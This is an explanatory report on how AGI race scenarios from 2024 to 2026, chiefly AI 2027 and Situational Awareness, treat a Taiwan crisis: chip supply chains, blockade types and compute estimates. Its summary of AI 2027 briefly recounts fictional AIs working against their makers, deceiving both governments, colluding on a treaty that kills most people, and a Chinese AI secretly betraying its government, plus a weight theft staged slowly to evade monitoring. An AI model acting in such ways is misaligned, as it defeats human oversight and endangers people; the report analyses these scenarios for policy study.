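# Taiwan crises in published AGI race scenarios, 2024 to 2026

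## Why Taiwan appears in stories about a race to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Since 2024, researchers and strategists have published forecasts, essays and stories in which the United States and China compete to build it first. In some, China blockades or attacks Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that China claims as its own territory. In others, Chinese leaders consider doing so but hold back, and some works leave Taiwan out.

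Taiwan matters to the race because its factories make most of the best AI chips. Developers need computing power (compute) to train and run advanced AI, and compute depends mainly on the number and quality of their chips. American companies can buy Taiwan's chips freely, while US and allied export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. American companies would therefore lose more if the supply stopped, and a Chinese government that feared losing the race might see an advantage in stopping it.

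### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips, pay other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the chips' circuits onto silicon wafers in its factories, called fabs. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML for the finest circuits. This process produces the logic die, the part of the chip that computes.

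The logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to store data and feed it to the logic at high speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging, which sets the logic die and stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls its process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough for a modern AI chip, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

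Taiwan dominates two steps of chipmaking, fabrication and packaging, and has a smaller but growing part in memory. Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Micron opened a plant in Taichung, Taiwan, that will package and test high-bandwidth memory.

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chip production run from about 60 percent to over 90, largely because people define "advanced" differently. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics put Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 62 percent, using 2024 data. Somewhat older numbers from the market research firm TrendForce, cited in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, give Taiwan 68 percent of capacity for the 16/14-nanometer generation and newer, and 80 percent for processes that use EUV machines. Most readers will have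 seen the figure "over 90 percent," but the 62 percent figure has the advantage of a stated basis. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) gives "over 90 percent" as the share of TSMC, which also has fabs abroad. Taiwan's foreign minister, who has an interest in a high number, claims it for the island, along with about the same share of the world's AI servers, in remarks reported in ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026).

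The wafer figures probably understate AI's dependence on Taiwan. All of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is in Taiwan, and its American fabs send every chip there for packaging, including Nvidia's dies from Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, but 80 to 85 percent of the CoWoS supply once TSMC had expanded it. In a shortage, AI companies could try to outbid phone makers for wafers from fabs elsewhere, though they would have to rework their designs, but there is no comparable pool of packaging capacity to bid for.

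The growth of AI also depends on memory chips from South Korea, which a story focused on Taiwan alone leaves out. Packaging was the tightest step in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then took its place, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

### Stock and flow

A country's stock of compute is the chips already running in its data centers, and the flow is the new chips it adds each year. A blockade of Taiwan would reduce the flow first, because a finished chip needs electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts, but nothing more from the fab that made it. If ships and aircraft stopped leaving Taiwan, the AI chips already installed in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would keep working. Without replacements, the stock would shrink as chips failed, but this would take years.

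*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, projects that China's stock of AI chips will double from 1.5 million to 3 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in the year to mid-2026. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Of the 1.5 million H100e added, 450,000 come from smuggled Nvidia chips, 250,000 from legal imports and 800,000 from chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. A cut-off from Taiwan would end the first two sources but would not affect the 3 million H100e already installed. Whether Huawei's output would continue depends on how far China can make such chips without Taiwan, and authors disagree about that.

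At any moment, some chips have left the fab but still await packaging, and a blockade would strand them on the island. But buyers who expect a disruption can stockpile in advance. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US rules closed that market.

How much a blockade matters to the race depends on how near AGI is. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a year without deliveries leaves it with half the compute it would otherwise have had. That is a heavy loss if the decisive systems are still years away. But some authors expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. If that is a few months off, the outcome will depend mostly on the chips already installed. Two scenarios can therefore agree on every fact about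 Taiwan and still differ on whether a blockade would decide the race or barely affect it.

### Quarantine, blockade, invasion, sabotage

China has several ways to pressure Taiwan, and they differ in who carries them out and how they affect the chip supply.

The mildest crisis is a quarantine, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, defined in 2024 as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic in a given area. China's coast guard would lead it, supported by the navy and a militia of fishing vessels. In one version, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules", requires every cargo ship bound for Taiwan to file papers with Chinese authorities, and boards those that refuse. Other governments would not see this as an act of war, which makes it awkward to respond to. Only 13 percent of the American experts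 in a CSIS survey were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. The effect on AI might be small, because chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air, so inspections at the ports alone could leave chip exports unaffected.

A blockade is a military campaign to cut off traffic to and from Taiwan. China's armed forces would run it, and the coast guard would help enforce it. Lin, Hart and colleagues describe three versions in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. The heaviest, which they consider the most plausible, opens with missile strikes to win control of the air, the sea and information. In a lighter version, submarines mine the harbor mouths but China doesn't fire at targets on land. The lightest version has neither mines nor strikes on land. Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy and reportedly holds less than two months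 of coal and gas for its power stations, so a long blockade would deprive the fabs of electricity as well as keep chips from leaving. It could also turn into an invasion if Taiwan refused to give in.

In an invasion, China would land troops to take the island. Bloomberg Economics expects an invasion to begin with a massive wave of strikes on Taiwan, and perhaps on nearby American bases, and expects that China would probably blockade the island as well. The fabs could be damaged or shut down even if no one targeted them, because many military targets are close to industrial areas, cyberattacks could cut off power and water, and engineers might not come to work. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023 and found that every author thought an invasion less likely than a blockade.

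Fab sabotage, the deliberate disabling or destruction of chip factories, is the one form of crisis that China would not necessarily start. Taiwan might do it to keep an invader from capturing the fabs. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States openly threaten to destroy them, perhaps through an automatic mechanism triggered by an invasion, so that Chinese leaders would expect conquest to bring an economic crisis. They suggested that Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at fabs on the mainland. Elbridge Colby, before he took up a senior post at the Pentagon, went further and argued that the destruction of TSMC should not be left to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

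Disabling Taiwan's fabs may not require explosives. TechCentral (2024) carried an agency story in which unnamed people familiar with the matter said that ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced machines if China invades, and that ASML can do so remotely. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) argues that China could block the remote method by cutting the fifteen fiber-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet before the signal went out. Critics reply that sabotage is unnecessary because China could not keep the fabs running without foreign parts and support. McKinney doubts this and thinks that, given time, Chinese engineers would find a good enough solution, as they did with an older generation of lithography.

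China's own reason for sabotaging the fabs would be to deny chips to its rivals. McKinney observes that the more chips US export controls withhold from China in peacetime, the less China has left to lose if a war ends all access. He adds that if China fails to develop substitutes, seizing Taiwan's industry may come to seem like the only way to get ahead in computing. A scenario writer can therefore use export controls to explain why China would try to destroy the fabs or why it would try to seize them.

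### The texts, and six questions to put to them

The main works fall into a few genres.

- **Dated forecast:** *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 and which runs month by month.
- **Essays and strategy papers:** Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024); *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang; and *Superpowers and AGI*.
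- **Takeover stories:** *AI 2040* and others that follow the race on to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.
- **War-first scenarios:** stories in which fighting over Taiwan breaks out before anyone has AGI.

The literature also includes calculations of how much compute each side would lose in a Taiwan crisis, and tabletop exercises in which people play governments or companies and decide what to do as events unfold.

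These works can be compared on six questions: who acts, when, why, how much compute China has at that point, how far the crisis escalates, and what the United States does. On motive, von Sydow found that the older literature on a Taiwan conflict rested almost entirely on military capabilities and political attitudes. Stories about AGI can add another motive, the preventive attack, in which a government strikes now because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. Whether that motive is believable depends a good deal on how much compute China has, since China has less reason to gamble if it is close behind than if it is falling further behind.

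Readers cannot learn from these works how likely a crisis is. According to von Sydow, a complete forecast states an outcome, a probability and a time frame, while a scenario describes a plausible future that need not be probable. *AI 2027* has features of both. It has dates and draws on trend extrapolation, but Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they concede that "much of this is guesswork". Readers can use such a text to see what its authors assume about chips, governments and the speed of AI progress, and to check each step from one event to the next. But every added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about one in nine. Agreement between scenarios is also weak evidence, because several of the later ones borrow their cast from *AI 2027*.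 Surveys of experts come closer to giving a probability. In 2022 CSIS asked 64 China specialists about the following ten years; 52 percent thought it "likely" or "very likely" that China would use force short of invasion against Taiwan, and 8 percent said the same of an invasion. However, as von Sydow points out, it is unclear what probability "likely" stood for.

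## AI 2027: how a month-by-month forecast treats Taiwan

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders talk about blockading or invading Taiwan as early as mid-2026 and are preparing to invade by the end of 2027, but they never attack. Instead, they steal an American AI model and gather most of their chips into a single project. The words "Taiwan" and "Taiwanese" appear only seven times in the full text, including its two endings and 23 appendices, and always in passing.

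Five people wrote AI 2027, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as lead author. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. They worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. They call accurate prediction impossible, but they think the attempt is useful, just as it is useful for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan.

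AI 2027 uses two fictional companies in place of real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese one. OpenBrain's models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and each helps build the next. The scenario follows one storyline until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using a model that seems to be working against its makers. It then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

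### From talk of a blockade to the theft of a model

AI 2027 first raises the possibility of a Taiwan crisis in its entry for mid-2026. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, built up by smuggling chips made in Taiwan, buying older chips, and making its own, which are about three years behind the best. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's top leader, the General Secretary of the Communist Party, has always preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies. Hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalize Chinese AI research.

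Other Party members discuss extreme ways to "neutralize the West's chip advantage". AI 2027 names two, a blockade of Taiwan and a full invasion, and poses both only as questions. Nobody in the story weighs the downsides or asks how the United States would respond. The word "neutralize" suggests that the aim is to deny chips to the Americans. No one proposes capturing the fabs and running them for China, or mentions a quarantine or fab sabotage.

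AI 2027 also has China's algorithms falling behind, because its weaker models are less help with AI research. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. China's leaders have to decide when to steal them. They will probably get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. If they act now, they get Agent-1, but if they wait for a better model, they may no longer be able to get in.

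Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. That month OpenBrain shows the model to the US government, where officials are most interested in its hacking ability, which is only a little below that of the best humans. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. According to a footnote, first place always goes to the crisis of the moment, "maybe an arms buildup around Taiwan", a new war in the Middle East or upheaval at home. A Taiwan crisis would therefore compete with AI for the President's attention, but no link between the two is stated here.

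The theft takes less than two hours. An insider's credentials give the attackers control of 25 servers that run the model, and each server leaks about 4 percent of the weights, slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in network traffic. One of OpenBrain's monitoring AIs still detects the transfer. The President authorizes retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has already moved much of its compute to a site with no outside network connections.

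Both sides then "signal seriousness by repositioning military assets around Taiwan", which is the most either military does around the island in the whole scenario. They are responding to the theft and the cyberattacks, and Taiwan seems to be involved because the two militaries already face each other there. AI 2027 covers the move in half a sentence and leaves out which forces moved, whether they went home again and what Taiwan's government did. The next chapter is about improvements to OpenBrain's algorithms, and Taiwan doesn't come up again for six months.

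### August 2027

By August 2027 in the scenario, the intelligence explosion is under way. OpenBrain announced in July that it had achieved AGI and released a cheap model that outperforms its typical employee. The White House now asks whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". China's leaders also conclude that small differences in AI today mean critical gaps in military power tomorrow. Both governments therefore accept the reasoning behind a preventive attack.

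The United States tightens its export controls on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also prepares options in case its lead is threatened. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to take the data centers of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. As a final option, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan "kinetic attacks on Chinese datacenters", meaning physical attacks rather than hacking.

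China is two months behind the United States. Its AI systems multiply its research speed by 10, compared with 25 for the American ones, and the new export controls will probably widen the gap. Without its spy, China must now train its own models. Chinese doves suggest another attempt to steal weights, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data center. Hawks "urge action against Taiwan", and the only stated reason is that TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China is also interested in an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere, and the chapter ends before it decides what to do.

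The 80 percent figure is for all of TSMC, so it would include chips made in Arizona. It also leaves out packaging and memory, which means it doesn't quite measure what a blockade would stop. AI 2027 doesn't specify what "action" the hawks want, which could be anything from inspecting ships to landing troops.

The American plan to attack data centers would hurt China immediately by destroying some of the chips it already has, while the Chinese plan to act against Taiwan would only cut the supply of new ones. With superintelligence only months away, the American plan would do far more damage. Yet no one in Beijing proposes attacking American data centers to destroy their chips, at least in this chapter.

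The United States does not carry out its plan. In October, when researchers ask OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, their opponents reply that a slowdown would give up the country's lead. The government could protect the lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably require physical strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both options "seem extreme and unlikely".

### The race ending

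In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to go on using Agent-4. The text doesn't mention Taiwan again.

By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China is desperate for both sides to slow down. The General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also persuaded him that the AIs might escape human control. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and the race continues.

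A Taiwan crisis would be easiest to motivate at this point. A leader who thinks his government may soon fall, and whose best offer the other side has just refused, has about as strong a reason for a preventive attack as anyone could have. AI 2027 doesn't show him considering one or explain why not.

After that the AIs increasingly run events. In 2028 OpenBrain's Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building dangerous new weapons, and a Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about the US. Both countries build huge numbers of drones and missiles. In 2029 they agree to stop, and to replace their AIs with a shared successor that is supposed to serve both nations. The two AIs, which don't care about people, designed the treaty as a trick, and in mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The US and Chinese governments never go to war with each other.

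### The slowdown ending

China comes closer to war in the ending that turns out better for humanity. In that ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model that researchers can monitor. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable.

In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. Chinese researchers could sometimes make up for missing chips with clever ideas when humans still did the research, but AIs now do all the AI research on both sides, so the side with more chips also has more researchers.

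China fears that America will build a lead it can never overcome. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. The scenario then mentions the island for the last time: "They were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway…" Earlier in the story, hawks had urged action and forces had moved, but no one had begun preparing to invade. The word "anyway" implies that China has reasons for invading that don't depend on AI, in which case the race affects when it might attack more than whether it wants to. A footnote to the same passage cites *Superintelligence Strategy* for the idea that the logic of nuclear deterrence partly applies to AGI.

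Diplomats consider five options: do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge the two countries' research, or set up an international regulator. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technical means of checking that the other keeps its word, so both do nothing. The United States tightens export controls again and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware with several functions, including reporting the chips' location.

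The United States also keeps hacking DeepCent. These attacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow China's progress by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent by February 2028. The main Chinese site is so secure that the most promising targets are now its outside supplies, including deliveries of new chips. The story therefore includes an American hacking campaign against China's chip supply.

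In February 2028 OpenBrain's model Safer-3 gives the President three options: hold back and let China win, race as hard as possible, or make a deal. It warns that China might respond to an all-out race with war, possibly nuclear, and notes that China is already making "vague threats to that effect". The President chooses to race. He thinks that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably strike a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

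A betrayal by the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, prevents the war. In July 2028 it secretly offers to act against its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. The American and Chinese AIs design a treaty that both countries accept, under which each will replace its chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. Fabs start making these chips in August. AI 2027 doesn't mention where the fabs are, but if the advanced ones are still mainly in Taiwan, the peace depends on the same factories that the hawks wanted to cut off. Around 2030 a bloodless coup, with help from the AIs, replaces the Communist Party with an elected government. This would presumably also end the dispute over Taiwan, though the scenario doesn't state it.

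China considers war here but not in the race ending, which is odd because in that ending it is further behind and its leader is more frightened. The difference in compute may explain this. In the race ending, the President never hands the other companies' data centers to OpenBrain, so OpenBrain has only about twice DeepCent's compute, and Chinese leaders might still hope to catch up. This is a guess, and the story would be just as plausible if China considered war only in the race ending.

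### How much compute China has

The most detailed figures are in the footnote for mid-2026 in which China's stock doubles to 3 million H100e. It gives the number of chips from each source as well as their computing power:

| Source of the new chips | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | about 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs made for China | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 |

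The smuggled chips make up about 2 percent of China's new chips but supply 30 percent of its new compute, because each is equivalent to 7.5 H100s. A Huawei chip is equivalent to 0.4 H100s, and a legally imported one to 0.25. Together, the smuggled and imported chips supply 47 percent of the compute China adds. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore deprive China of nearly half its own new compute, in addition to any American losses, though no one in the story mentions this.

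If 3 million H100e is 12 percent of the world's AI compute, the world has about 25 million. China's later totals can be calculated from footnotes that give the size of its largest site and that site's share of the country's compute. In February 2027 the site has 2 million H100e, or 40 percent, so China has about 5 million. By August the site has 5 million, or 60 percent, so China has a little over 8 million. China's share of the world total has fallen to 10 percent, though, because the rest of the world is adding chips faster. American companies together have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent.

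These numbers are rough and not fully consistent. A footnote for September puts "the project", apparently OpenBrain's, at 100 million H100e, but the August figures imply a world total of only about 83 million, of which OpenBrain's fifth would be about 17 million. The ratios between the two countries are probably a better guide to what Kokotajlo and colleagues intended than any single total.

AI 2027 also doesn't break down China's new chips by source after mid-2026. China's stock nearly triples in the following year, even though its own chips are years behind and US export controls are getting stricter. A blockade of Taiwan would wreck China's own program if the growth comes mostly from smuggling, but China could do without Taiwan's chips if most of it comes from Huawei.

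### Theft and centralization instead of Taiwan's chips

In AI 2027, China has a tenth of the world's compute but stays within a few months of the lead for most of 2027. It keeps up by stealing the results of American computing and concentrating its own compute.

Stealing the weights gives China Agent-2, which it lacked the chips to train. Agent-2 can also do AI research, and at OpenBrain it triples how fast algorithms improve. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, so a country short of chips can make up some of the difference with better algorithms.

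Agent-2 also helps DeepCent get more out of inferior chips. China has to link more and weaker chips of several kinds, and many of them can't use CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers rely on, so its training runs are slower and fail more often. In the story, fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, which suits an AI worker very well, and within a month or so of the theft DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. This is a convenient assumption. If the problems were harder to fix, DeepCent would fall further behind, and the hawks would have a better case for cutting off the American supply.

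Centralization means putting the country's chips and researchers under one project. In mid-2026 the General Secretary creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center and secure housing for researchers. More than 80 percent of China's new chips go there. At first the DeepCent-led group uses only about half of China's AI compute, because the rest runs things like recommendation algorithms or is spread across many small clusters. By August 2027 the group has about three quarters.

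The effect is large because American compute is divided among competitors. In August 2027, the United States has seven times as much compute as China, but OpenBrain has only two to three times as much as DeepCent, and the gap between those two companies determines which one builds the next model first.

Taiwan comes back into the story when these methods stop working. The hawks speak up in August 2027, just after China has lost its last spy and can no longer copy American designs. In the slowdown ending, China considers war in December, after better security has made another theft very difficult and the President has centralized American compute. The plot is consistent with China turning to force when it runs out of easier ways to keep up, though Kokotajlo and colleagues never state this as a rule. If that pattern holds, better security at American AI companies might make an attack on Taiwan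 more tempting.

Centralization also makes China more vulnerable to attack, because a site with 60 percent of the country's AI compute is an obvious target for the strikes the Pentagon is planning. The site is next to what AI 2027 calls the largest nuclear power plant in the world, so a missile attack would risk far more than the loss of some chips. AI 2027 doesn't discuss this risk, although it may be one of the better reasons the Americans never attack.

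### Should China have blockaded at once?

One reader objected that if China's leaders believed this forecast, they should probably blockade Taiwan immediately. In both endings the future is mostly in American hands, and China's shortage of chips is crippling if AGI is only a couple of years away. A blockade would be the only fast way to even out access to chips, and China could attempt it without a full invasion. The reader also cautioned that a blockade might escalate, and that if AGI took longer than expected, China's own chipmakers might catch up without one.

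Kokotajlo and colleagues added dated notes about their timelines to the web edition later in 2025, but left the main story's passages on Taiwan unchanged. They never explain why the hawks lose the argument, though the story contains material for several replies.

One reason China doesn't blockade Taiwan in 2026 in AI 2027 is that its leaders don't know how the race will end. In mid-2026 the General Secretary has only just accepted that AGI matters. Even in May 2027, most American politicians and officials still underestimate how fast AI is improving. A blockade in 2026 would mean risking war over a forecast that hardly anyone in power believed. By August 2027, when the danger is plain, the decisive systems are a few months away.

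By then a blockade would achieve little. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. If the world's stock of compute doubles every eight to twelve months, as the story's figures suggest, four months without new chips would leave American companies with 70 to 80 percent of the compute they would otherwise have had. That would slow them down a little, but it would hardly make up for a sevenfold gap between the United States and China.

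An earlier blockade would narrow the American lead more, but would not close it. If China blockaded Taiwan in mid-2026, and the United States already had the 70 percent of the world's compute that it has a year later, the United States would have about 17.5 million H100e to China's 3 million, or nearly six to one. Even on the generous assumption that the Americans got no new chips and Huawei kept producing 800,000 H100e a year without help from Taiwan, the ratio after a year would still be more than four to one.

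A blockade would give China time to improve its own chips or to negotiate. In the story, American compute more than triples between mid-2026 and August 2027, and OpenBrain's research in 2027 is limited mainly by the compute available for experiments. A blockade would prevent most of that growth and so delay superintelligence for everyone. The delay might be very valuable to a government that otherwise expects to lose, so the objection still has some force against the mid-2026 chapter, where China's leaders drop the idea without any visible argument.

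China also has a reason to wait, but it weakens over time. In 2026 China still gets nearly half of its new compute from chips that a blockade would cut off. McKinney argued that, in general, each new round of export controls leaves China with less to lose by attacking, unless smuggling replaces the lost chips. The plot of *AI 2027* fits this argument. The Americans tighten their controls in August 2027, and the hawks urge action in the same chapter.

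Another reader thought China was at least as likely as the United States to be ahead in AI after 2026, since Chinese models had been catching up quickly. If so, Chinese leaders would have little reason to risk a blockade, because the case for one depends on believing both that AGI is near and that China will lose the race to build it.

### If AGI comes later

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived, were "somewhat longer". They added a note in November 2025 to correct the common reading of the title as meaning that they expected AGI in 2027. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because AGI might take much longer than expected but can't arrive before today, so the later years together hold a lot of probability even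 if none is as likely as 2027.

AI 2027 puts the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best programmer at an AI company faster and more cheaply, in March 2027, but Lifland's median forecast at publication was 2030. In July 2025 the group updated its model, which pushed the median back another year and a half, though the group still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In the scenario, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027, but the group thinks this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

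The timeline matters for Taiwan because a blockade takes time to work. In AI 2027, about a year and a half passes between the first talk of a blockade and superintelligence. If the events of 2027 took five years instead of one, American companies would need several more generations of Taiwanese chips to reach superintelligence, and a blockade could deprive them of most of the compute they were counting on. But the extra years would also help China's own chipmakers. China would therefore be most tempted to attack if AGI were far enough away that the chips already installed wouldn't settle the race, but close enough that Huawei couldn't catch up in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose their most likely year instead of their median, and so picked a future in which China has relatively little to gain from a blockade.

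## Essays and strategy papers: Situational Awareness, Superintelligence Strategy and Superpowers and AGI

Strategy papers about AGI argue for a policy, so they rarely specify who would attack Taiwan, when, or what would happen next. This report covers them mainly for their reasoning, which scenario writers reuse. *AI 2027* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* when China considers war, and the scenario's officials fear a six-month gap in AI for much the same reasons Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a year earlier.

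### Why a short lead would matter

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that AGI could arrive around 2027, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that the United States must build it first. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is an AI investor (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), so he has a financial stake in the rapid progress he predicts.

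Aschenbrenner's case depends on the claim, made in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, that superintelligence would speed up research on every weapon at once. A country that falls behind in one kind of weapon can usually make up for it with others, but he thinks this would not work for a country that fell behind in superintelligence. A billion automated scientists might get through a century of military progress in less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons.

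He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

If the intelligence explosion is fast, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find that country's submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable its missile launchers. These are conjectures, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as one large enough for complete world domination.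 Even if AI could eventually provide such an advantage, a lead of a few months might not be enough, and the leader might not be able to build the new weapons before its rival reacted.

The claim implies that the losing side has a strong reason to strike first, and Aschenbrenner accepts this. In a footnote, he expects a limited window before the leader pulls away for good, and "a big incentive" during that window to disable the enemy's superintelligence clusters, which are very large groups of AI chips that work together. These targets are data centers, and the footnote doesn't mention fabs.

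### Two dates in 2027

At the end of the same chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that the world is already dangerous, with Russia at war in Eastern Europe, fighting in the Middle East, and a Chinese Communist Party that "views taking Taiwan as its destiny". He expects the AGI race to make it more dangerous. He notes an "eerie convergence" between the date when he expects AGI, about 2027, and the date by which Taiwan watchers think China will be ready to invade, also 2027, though he puts a question mark after both. He sees a "real chance" that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war. The essay's introduction also predicts an all-out race with China, or an all-out war if the US is unlucky.

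The second date is when China would be able to invade, not necessarily when it would decide to, and it comes from how US officials interpret a goal set for China's armed forces. The two dates could also coincide by chance. China wanted to rule Taiwan long before the AI race, and Aschenbrenner doesn't describe anyone in Beijing choosing 2027 because of AGI.

He does hint at a connection. He expects the convergence to "heighten as the world wakes up to AGI", and asks readers to imagine that in 1960 most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin, where American and Soviet forces faced each other. The comparison suggests that chips would make an existing dispute more dangerous. But it leaves open whether China would want to capture or destroy the fabs, and he doesn't describe a blockade or an American response.

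A war in 2027 would also upset Aschenbrenner's own timetable. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the same essay, he predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, that the intelligence explosion will be under way by 2028 or 2029, and that superintelligence will exist by 2030. The government's project would need "hundreds of millions of GPUs", while the figures in *AI 2027* imply that the whole world had only about 25 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026. Chipmakers would therefore have to produce most of the project's chips after 2027, and they could hardly do so if a war had stopped production in Taiwan. Although Aschenbrenner calls war a backdrop, on his schedule it would probably delay superintelligence by years. *AI 2027* is less exposed to this problem because it has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027.

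### Data centers before fabs

*Situational Awareness* has a chapter on the "trillion-dollar cluster", a data center complex that would use about 100 gigawatts, or roughly a fifth of the electricity the United States generates. Aschenbrenner would like more fabs in America but thinks it matters more to have the data centers there. He compares having fabs abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and having AGI data centers abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. A foreign government could seize a data center on its territory or copy the model inside it. He would rather rely on Japan and South Korea for new fabs because American fab projects have been slow and expensive.

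This ranking makes sense if AGI is close. A host government that seized a data center would take some of the existing compute and perhaps the AGI, while a war over Taiwan would cut only the supply of new chips. But the two uranium comparisons are hard to reconcile. Foreign deposits seem tolerable in one chapter but alarming in another, where they are in Berlin. The difference is presumably whether the uranium is somewhere likely to become a battlefield, which is a reason to worry about Taiwan's fabs in particular, regardless of how the average foreign fab ranks.

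Taiwan is also missing from *The Project*, where he proposes an alliance to build superintelligence. He models it on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He would invite Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO countries for their industry. He doesn't explain why he leaves Taiwan out. Perhaps he expects fabs elsewhere to replace Taiwan's, or thinks a formal alliance would provoke China. He wants the government to protect American data centers from sabotage and "outright attack", but suggests nothing similar for the fabs that would supply them.

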